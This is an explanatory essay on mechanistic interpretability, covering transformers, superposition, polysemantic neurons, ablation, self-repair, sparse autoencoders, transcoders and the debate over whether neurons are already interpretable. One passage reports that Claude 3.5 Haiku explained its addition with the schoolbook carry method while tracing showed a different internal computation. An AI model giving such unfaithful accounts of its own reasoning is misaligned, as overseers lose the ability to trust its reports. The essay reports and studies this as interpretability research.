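# Why building learned AI that humans can understand from the inside is still an open problem

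## What does it mean to understand a learned system from the inside?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained systems arrive at their outputs. The field exists because programmers can't learn how these systems work by reading their code, as they can with a conventional program. The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour comes from training on data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

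People want to understand how such systems work so that they can control them better, monitor them for dangerous behaviour, and know when to trust them in places like hospitals. Scientists also want to learn from them. A network that predicts protein structures, for example, presumably represents something about proteins that biologists don't yet know.

### From training to a prediction

A network consists mostly of *weights*, numbers that stay fixed once training is over. A language model has billions of them. The network processes an input by combining it with the weights through many steps of multiplication and addition. The intermediate results are its *activations*, which change with each input.

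Training sets the weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The *loss* measures how wrong the prediction was. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The training algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. The loss depends only on the output, so two sets of weights that give the same probabilities have the same loss, no matter how tidy or tangled the computation behind them is.

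Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Given the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a transformer goes through these steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This is the *embedding*. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.
2. Each token's vector starts off a *residual stream*, which is a running total at that token's position. Every later layer takes its input from the total and adds its own result back in.
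3. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At position i, a head gives each position j up to that point a share A_ij, with the shares summing to one, and adds W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j to the stream. Here x_j is the stream at position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. A head could in this way bring information about "Dallas" to the position of "is".
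4. *MLP layers* (for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. Each contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and adds the result back to the stream.
5. After many rounds of attention and MLP (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers), the *unembedding* converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. "Austin" should come out on top. The model appends the chosen token and runs again for the next.

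Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. Its contents are the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added, which gives researchers a starting point for analysis. A model without layers has only the embedding and unembedding matrices. It can only guess the next token from the present one ("Obama" after "Barack"), and a person could read it off as a table. In a model with layers, what one head adds early stays in the stream until a much later part uses or cancels it, and there are many more possible routes from input to output.

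A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". Networks tend to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called *superposition*, so a feature need not have its own neuron. A *circuit* is the set of internal parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

### Three demands on one system

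The goal is a single system that meets three demands. It should learn its behaviour from data. Its language and decisions should be of the kind a person could have produced. People should be able to follow the internal workings that produce those outputs. The second demand applies only to outputs, so the system doesn't have to compute the way a brain does. No one could currently check whether it did, because science has no mechanistic account of how people produce text.

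Systems that meet two of the three have existed for a long time. Joseph Weizenbaum built one of them, ELIZA, at MIT in the early 1960s, and Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). ELIZA held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist, a role Weizenbaum chose because a psychiatrist can be ignorant of almost everything and still seem convincing. Its replies come from a script of rules. As *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains, the program swaps certain words (I becomes YOU), finds the highest-ranked keyword, matches the sentence against that keyword's templates, and fills in a reply. One rule in Weizenbaum's published script has the keyword DREAMT and the template "0 YOU DREAMT 0", where each 0 stands for any run of words. If someone types "I dreamt about trains", the rule can return "REALLY, ABOUT TRAINS" or "HAVE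 YOU EVER FANTASIED ABOUT TRAINS WHILE YOU WERE AWAKE". Anyone can trace the reply to the line that produced it, but ELIZA learned none of its rules because Weizenbaum wrote them by hand.

Decision trees and additive models are learned and readable, but they can't hold a conversation. A generalised additive model computes F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i), which means it passes each input through its own learned curve and adds up the results. A model of house prices might have one curve for floor area and another for age, and a person can look at each curve to see what it contributes. But treating each input separately makes the model unsuitable for language. In a purely additive model of film reviews, "not" and "bad" each add a fixed amount to the score, whatever words are next to them, so the model gets "not bad" wrong. Extensions add terms for pairs of inputs, but the meaning of a paragraph depends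 on interactions among many more words.

Large language models meet the first two demands but not the third. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports on a three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona, and much less often when it wasn't. Nobody can fully explain how even this model, now several generations old, produces a sentence.

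### Two adders

Why not just judge a system by what it does? Suppose two machines have learned addition from all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. The first has memorised the answers. Given longer numbers, it looks up only the last two digits of each, which is all its table covers. The second has learned to carry. In each column it adds the two digits, plus 1 if the two digits in the column to the right add up to ten or more. It writes down the last digit of the result, except in the leftmost column, where it writes the whole result.

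| Sum | Correct answer | Memorising adder | Carrying adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 58 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 347 + 285 | 632 | 132 | 632 |
| 347 + 258 | 605 | 105 | 505 |

Both machines get every two-digit sum right, so testing them on two-digit sums can't tell them apart. On three-digit sums the memoriser is always wrong. The carrying adder is usually right, but it carries into the hundreds column only when the tens digits add up to ten or more by themselves. In 347 + 258 the tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from 7 + 8 brings the total to 10, so the machine fails to carry into the hundreds. This happens whenever the tens digits add up to nine and the units digits to ten or more, which is 4.5% of three-digit sums. Someone who tried ten at random would see no mistake about 63% of the time and might reasonably conclude that the machine can add.

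*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that pretrained language models, which write the leftmost digit of a sum first, look only one column ahead for carries. This works reasonably well for adding two numbers but much worse for adding several, because carries then cascade across columns more often.

Real models also do something like memorising, though it is subtler than using a lookup table. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they held back a random 30% of the sums for testing, the model got all of them right. They then held back a block of 441 sums in which both numbers were close to 50, and trained the model on the remaining 95% or more. The model did well near the edges of the block but failed in the middle, where it had no similar sums to draw on. Training it to write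 out its working digit by digit changed which sums it got wrong but did not eliminate the failures. For instance, it got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, because no training example contained the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column.

So outputs hold some evidence about mechanism, if the tester picks the right ones. Hu and colleagues could pick them because they already suspected a particular shortcut and built the test around it. When a model does thousands of different things, testers don't know in advance which shortcuts to look for.

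Sometimes a network's answers do not reveal how it computed them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition that wraps round at 59, the way hours wrap round at 12. Two of their networks place the numbers on circles, with the number a at angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. One adds the two angles, as on a clock face, and scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct c. The other takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points and works out which slice of the disc it falls in, like a slice of pizza. Its scores follow |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). The extra factor does not involve c, so the same candidate wins under both formulas, except when a and b sit nearly opposite each other on the circle. The factor then shrinks towards zero and the candidates become hard to separate. The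 pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings at once. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4% with three. Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart because they had the scores and the internal vectors. On a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

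A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Two computations run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other uses what amounts to a memorised table to establish that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn in school, and presumably the one that many explanations in the training data describe.

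### Faithfulness and ablation

The reply was plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the system actually performs. An explanation can be clear and lead to the right answer every time, yet still be very unfaithful.

The basic tool for testing an explanation is *ablation*: remove or freeze an internal part and see how the output changes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has a clean example. A small model trained on Python code has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the researchers isolated a handful of neurons and connections that seemed to do the job. When they removed everything else in the model, the circuit still worked. When they deleted just those few connections, the model failed. The first result shows that the circuit is sufficient for the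 behaviour, and the second that it is necessary. (More demanding tests exist, and they raise problems of their own.)

Without an intervention of this kind, it is easy to mistake information that is present in a model for information the model uses. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained *probes* on the open-weight language model Olmo-3-7B as it added numbers. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They could recover whether a given column received a carry, but this alone does not show that the model uses the carry to add. When Dalton replaced activations with those from a matched sum with the opposite carry, the answer never changed as a flipped carry should change it, in 64 attempts. A more flexible method, which learns what part of the activations to swap, produced the expected change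 12.5% of the time on the fully trained model. Dalton allows that the swaps may have been in the wrong place, or that the model may spread the carry over many parts. Nobody yet has a confirmed account of how this model adds numbers.

### Parts, behaviours and whole models

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. By that standard, a person who knows the carrying adder's rule understands the adder, because they can predict the answer 505 before anyone runs the sum and they know which line to repair.

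Claims to understand real networks vary widely in scope, and the narrowest concern a single component. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next entry was a time ending in 5, and in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to a date around its founding gives the year of publication. "Adds 6 and 9" was a fair label for the feature, but it did not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

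A circuit explains one behaviour, such as closing a quotation or naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit, which goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, by suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" ones in their place. The model's answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence about how it handles that one prompt. The researchers estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and say that even then they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

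Only tiny models have been explained in full. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) explain the complete algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained to add, including why it does badly on one rare kind of sum. Explaining each behaviour separately is not enough to explain a whole model, because behaviours share parts. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that when a network learns subtraction as well as addition, some of the addition circuits end up serving both. Someone who studied such a network only on addition would describe those circuits correctly but incompletely, and could not tell that anything was missing.

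### Explaining afterwards or building for it

There are two broad ways to try to meet the third demand. *Post-hoc interpretability* means trying to explain a network after it has been trained in the ordinary way. Dalton's probes and the tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku are both post-hoc. Systems that are *interpretable by design* have a structure, or a training process, that makes the readable parts the ones that compute the output. The additive model is the clearest example, since its curves are the whole computation.

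*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, counts a system as interpretable by design if its readable parts belong to the computation that produces its answer, so that changing one of them changes the answer. The floor-area curve meets this test because changing it changes the predicted price. Dalton's probes do not, since Olmo-3-7B would add exactly as before if they were deleted. Most post-hoc methods likewise depend on a second model that approximates the first, and Gao and colleagues call the difference between the two the fidelity gap. Intervening on the network itself narrows the gap, but it produces many small, local findings that are hard to combine into a general account.

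The test is useful, but it only specifies where the readable part has to be, not whether people can read it. Every neuron in an ordinary transformer is also on the computation path, and most of them mean nothing to anybody. Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted measure of readability, and that proxies such as counting connections don't guarantee that a part has a clear meaning. They are also lenient about hybrid designs, some of which send information through a layer of named concepts but let more information bypass it through a side channel to keep performance up. The survey still classifies these as interpretable by design, with partial fidelity. If the side channel is wide enough, though, the named concepts might have very little effect on the output, and the only way to find out is to ablate them and see how much the output changes.

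## Why does ordinary training produce networks that are hard to read?

The training loss depends only on a network's output, so nothing pushes the weights towards a version of the network that people could follow more easily. Programmers, by contrast, have a reason to keep code readable, because they or their colleagues will have to repair it later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

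Take a residual stream with only two numbers per token, where the first is high for French text and the second for plural nouns. Now turn every vector in the stream by 45 degrees, and adjust the matrices that write to the stream and read from it to match. If R is the rotation, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WR⁻¹. Since (WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx, every later step gets the same input as before. The predictions and the loss are unchanged, but both numbers now respond to French and to plurals. There are infinitely many such rotations, and hardly any of them leave one number with one meaning. (Details of how real transformers rescale their vectors weaken this symmetry a little.)

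If a network's features are only rotated, researchers can look for the rotation that gives each feature its own dimension. No such rotation exists under superposition, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Training can also encourage superposition, because superposition lowers the loss under some conditions.

### Five features in two dimensions

The idea of superposition is older than language models. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) credits a formal definition to Paul Smolensky in 1990 and relates it to a long-running distinction between local coding, where one neuron represents one concept, and distributed coding, where a pattern across many neurons does. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that shaped current thinking, described in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They built a network small enough to draw and observed when superposition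 appeared.

The input x is a list of made-up features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions by computing Wx, then tries to recover the original list:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ reads the features back out, b is a list of adjustable constants (the bias), and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x̂, weighted so that some features count more than others.

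With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU stored only the two most important features at every sparsity level.

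Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU sets the two negative errors to zero but leaves false readings of 0.31 for features 2 and 5.

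| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5, with b = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

Suppose all five features matter equally, and add up the squared errors when each appears once, alone, at full strength. Keeping two features and ignoring three gives a total error of 3. The pentagon without the ReLU gives 7.5, and shrinking all its directions reduces this only to 3, the same as keeping two features. With the ReLU, the pentagon at its original size gives 0.95. A bias can remove the remaining error if the directions are also lengthened. When each direction's overlap with itself is 1.45, its overlap with each neighbour is 0.45, so a bias of −0.45 brings the active feature to 1 and its neighbours to 0. However, this makes weak features come out too weak, so that a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28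 instead of 0.5.

Collisions are harder to fix. In the last row of the table, features 1 and 3 are present, but the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. If each feature is present half the time, two or more of the five occur together in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would work badly. If each is present one time in ten, the figure is 8%, and at one time in a hundred it is 0.1%. When features are rare, halving their frequency halves the error from ignoring one but cuts the error from collisions to about a quarter. Below some frequency, storing every feature therefore produces less error than leaving some out, even with occasional collisions. Most of what a language model might represent is rare, since few sentences have anything to do with Dallas, rugby, or the tax treatment of pensions.

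### Neurons with several meanings

The pentagon is hard to read one number at a time. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis, the first of the two stored numbers is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A reading of 0.31 could mean feature 2, feature 5, or a weak feature 1. A number that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*, and one that responds to a single thing is called *monosemantic*.

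The best-known real example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, *Zoom In*, 2020). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to curves at particular angles, and *Curve Detectors* reports that these have no meaningful second function. *Toy Models of Superposition* explains why some neurons represent one feature and others several by two opposing pressures. A neuron's non-linear function acts on that neuron alone, which encourages features to line up with neurons, while superposition pushes them out of line. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the toy network a hidden layer of neurons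 with non-linear functions, those neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic as the features became rarer.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the rotated stream, the two features, French and plurals, occupy two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition, yet both numbers are polysemantic. Polysemanticity might also arise because the network stores features in some non-linear way, or because its representations have no separate features at all.

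The toy model also assumes that a feature is a direction, and that a longer vector means more of the same feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Hewitt trained a single vector that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. That shouldn't be possible if length only measured intensity. Hewitt searched for a vector that would do this, so the result doesn't show that models normally use directions this way. Still, the pentagon shows one storage scheme, and real networks may use others.

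### How much fits

Superposition has much more room in high-dimensional spaces than in two dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a mid-sized language model, two random directions overlap by only about 0.016. The number of directions that can fit with every pair's overlap below a fixed limit grows exponentially with the dimension. Sparsity still matters because small overlaps add up. With a hundred features active at once, the typical interference is about 0.16.

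Networks can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs networks that do logical operations on overlapping features, provided few are active at a time. A network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width roughly d^1.5, but it needs extra layers to reduce interference before it accumulates. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The proof counts the different tasks a network could be set up to do, since the network needs enough parameters to distinguish them. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constant factors, the construction gives about a million features and the upper limit is about eleven million, both far more than one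 feature per neuron. These results concern what weights could do and don't establish that training finds such weights.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connected superposition to the observation that larger models reliably have lower loss. They varied how strongly the toy model was pushed into superposition. When it stored nearly all features with overlaps, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, for many different distributions of feature frequency. This is plausibly because the average squared overlap between random directions is one over the dimension, so doubling the width halves the interference. They found the same pattern in open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. That choice makes the test somewhat easy to pass, because the representations of 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions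 have to overlap, whatever the neurons inside are doing. If this account is right, though, some of the performance gained from larger models comes from reduced interference, and a network prevented from overlapping its features would lose capacity.

### Backup parts

Even when researchers can pick out a component and guess its job, removing it to test the guess (ablation) can mislead them. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but removing those heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying.

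This is usually called *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of the effect to the way a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard length just before the unembedding. Removing one contribution often shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other contributions that favour the same answer. This made up for up to 30% of a removed attention head's direct effect. Some of the rest came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head and stop when it is removed. They also found that the repair is imperfect and varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

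A part can matter in normal operation and still look unnecessary when someone deletes it, because a backup part can take over. Deleting parts in groups helps, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of parts, and a researcher who doesn't know about a backup won't think to include it.

### Are neurons clean after all?

By 2023 most of the field had stopped using neurons as the unit of study and was training second networks, such as *sparse autoencoders*, to rewrite activations as a longer list of cleaner features. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that this approach lost two advantages of reading neurons directly, which requires no second trained network and identifies parts of the model that a researcher can remove.

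In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field should reverse course and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, so the essay partly retracts that paper. For example, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

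A second well-known example also fails. *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons, and the team assumed that later neurons would recover the feature from the group. Cammarata says none do, and knows of no other published circuit with that structure.

Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. In the essay, Cammarata describes retraining the network with ordinary architectural improvements, developed later, that help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, and Cammarata reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for types of car, but did not combine unrelated things in one neuron. The toy model, by contrast, handles a shortage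 of neurons by packing in extra features until they interfere with one another.

For language models, the claim rests on *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says these numbers are preliminary and depend on what counts as one thing. Even so, the 90% estimate is far above the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project started by Cammarata found interpretable in 2023.

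Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. According to the same summary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because having a label for each neuron may not be enough to understand what the network is doing, much as owning a dictionary of a language is not enough to follow a conversation in it.

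Potts's charge that the view rests on a hunch has been weaker since November, when Cammarata's colleagues published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is usually unrelated to the neuron's description. In a harder test, activations simulated from the description alone undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues also say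 that some neurons are polysemantic.

Work from outside Goodfire supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both a question about password-cracking software (called John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel, two inputs that seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, second networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, closely track single neurons in the original, so at least those features were already present in the original layer's neurons.

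The strongest objection is that too many neurons contribute to each token for anyone to follow, even if each contribution is clean. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the silencing test on 23 open models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000.

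### What would decide between the views

The V-shape claim is the easiest to check. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an older explainer, says that researchers had already looked for a shared trait. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, snakes and ferrets should have activated it, but only cats and cars did. If it detects V shapes, then plain Vs and other V-shaped objects should activate it, and cat faces and car fronts with the V edited out should not. If it still responds to the edited pictures, the old reading was right.

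InceptionV1 also provides evidence that a V shape wouldn't explain. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covers. The same work split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner pieces, but this is weaker evidence, because a method that looks for narrow features could presumably also split a sensible neuron for "cars" into types of car. The missing curves are harder for Cammarata to explain, since they seem to be represented only by combinations of neurons. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations matter.

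Testing the 90% figure for language models requires randomly chosen neurons, raters who don't know the hypothesis, and a rule for "one job" fixed in advance. It also requires labelling random mixtures of neurons as a control, because if their labels are equally convincing, the labels for single neurons are weak evidence. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the claim. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text will affect the answer, because people wanted interpretability so they could anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and a neuron with one job on ordinary web text may have another on the strange prompts they worry about.

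The two sides may also be talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, mainly because interference everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The relative sizes of the two parts make this plausible. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, all writing into a residual stream with 12,288 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, their outputs would have to overlap in the stream, unless most of them were writing the same few things. Researchers could then read individual neurons, but to follow what one part of the network passes to another, they would still have to separate signals that share the same space. An account in terms of neurons alone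 would settle the question in favor of Cammarata's side if it predicted what a large model does on prompts that weren't used to develop the account, including after researchers ablate the neurons it names.

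## How far can a finished network be taken apart and explained?

Most work on explaining finished networks since 2023 has studied a second, more readable network in place of part of the original. The second network never matches the original exactly, so each method leaves some of the original's behaviour unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of very many. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and collect the activation vectors x from one place, such as the residual stream halfway through the layers. They then train an encoder, which turns x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

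f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The list f is usually many times longer than x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and researchers keep these columns at length 1. The loss has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each active feature, and λ sets its strength. After training, a researcher labels a feature by looking at passages where it is strongly active, and can test the label by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations.

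For the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, an autoencoder with five features could learn the five directions of the pentagon and so undo the superposition. When only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the loss is (1 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 when the true value is 1, because lowering the strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Newer designs avoid this underestimate, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features.

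A harder problem comes up when features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength. Their directions add up to the same vector the network would store for feature 2 alone at strength 0.62. The autoencoder can't distinguish these cases, and the penalty favours the wrong one because it is smaller for one feature at 0.62 than for two at 1. Such coincidences are much rarer in thousands of dimensions. Still, the method finds a sparse description of the activations, which isn't necessarily the one the rest of the network uses. Readable features are weak evidence that the network uses it, since autoencoders trained on networks with random weights produce them too.

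Researchers usually measure the effect of the error, x − x̂, by replacing x with x̂, running the rest of the model, and seeing how much its loss goes up. This makes the effect look small, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which could degrade the model further.

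Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting the activations raises it to 12, and replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.2. The autoencoder then "recovers" 98% of the loss. But a model with a loss of 2.2 needs only about a twenty-fifth of the compute of a model with a loss of 2.0, according to the curve relating loss to compute that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models in 2022. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed with Bushnaq's general point but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for a given model, so these conversions are rough. They also don't measure how useful autoencoders are, since an incomplete description of a network can still be useful.

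### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder identifies the features present at one point in a model but doesn't explain how the model computed them. *Transcoders* go some way towards that. They have an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty too, but they take the input to an MLP layer and learn to predict the layer's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i

When a transcoder feature i in an early layer has activation f_i, it adds f_i times a fixed direction d_i to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer reads from the stream along a fixed direction e_j. The direct effect of i on j is therefore f_i (e_j · d_i), and e_j · d_i is the same for every input. In contrast, the size of one autoencoder feature's effect on another through an ordinary MLP layer depends on which of thousands of neurons are active.

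Transcoders also leave some error, and they don't cover attention heads. Even a transcoder that matched a layer's output perfectly on the training text could be using a different method, just as the memorising adder and the carrying adder give the same answer to every two-digit sum.

An *attribution graph* uses transcoder features to trace how a model arrived at one particular token. Lindsey and colleagues built theirs from a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can write to all the later layers as well as their own. Theirs had 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The procedure goes roughly like this:

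1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations, including how much each attention head attends to each position. Hold those attention shares fixed from here on.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the output is exactly the same as the original model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
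4. Remove the features and connections that make little difference, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Test the resulting account by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

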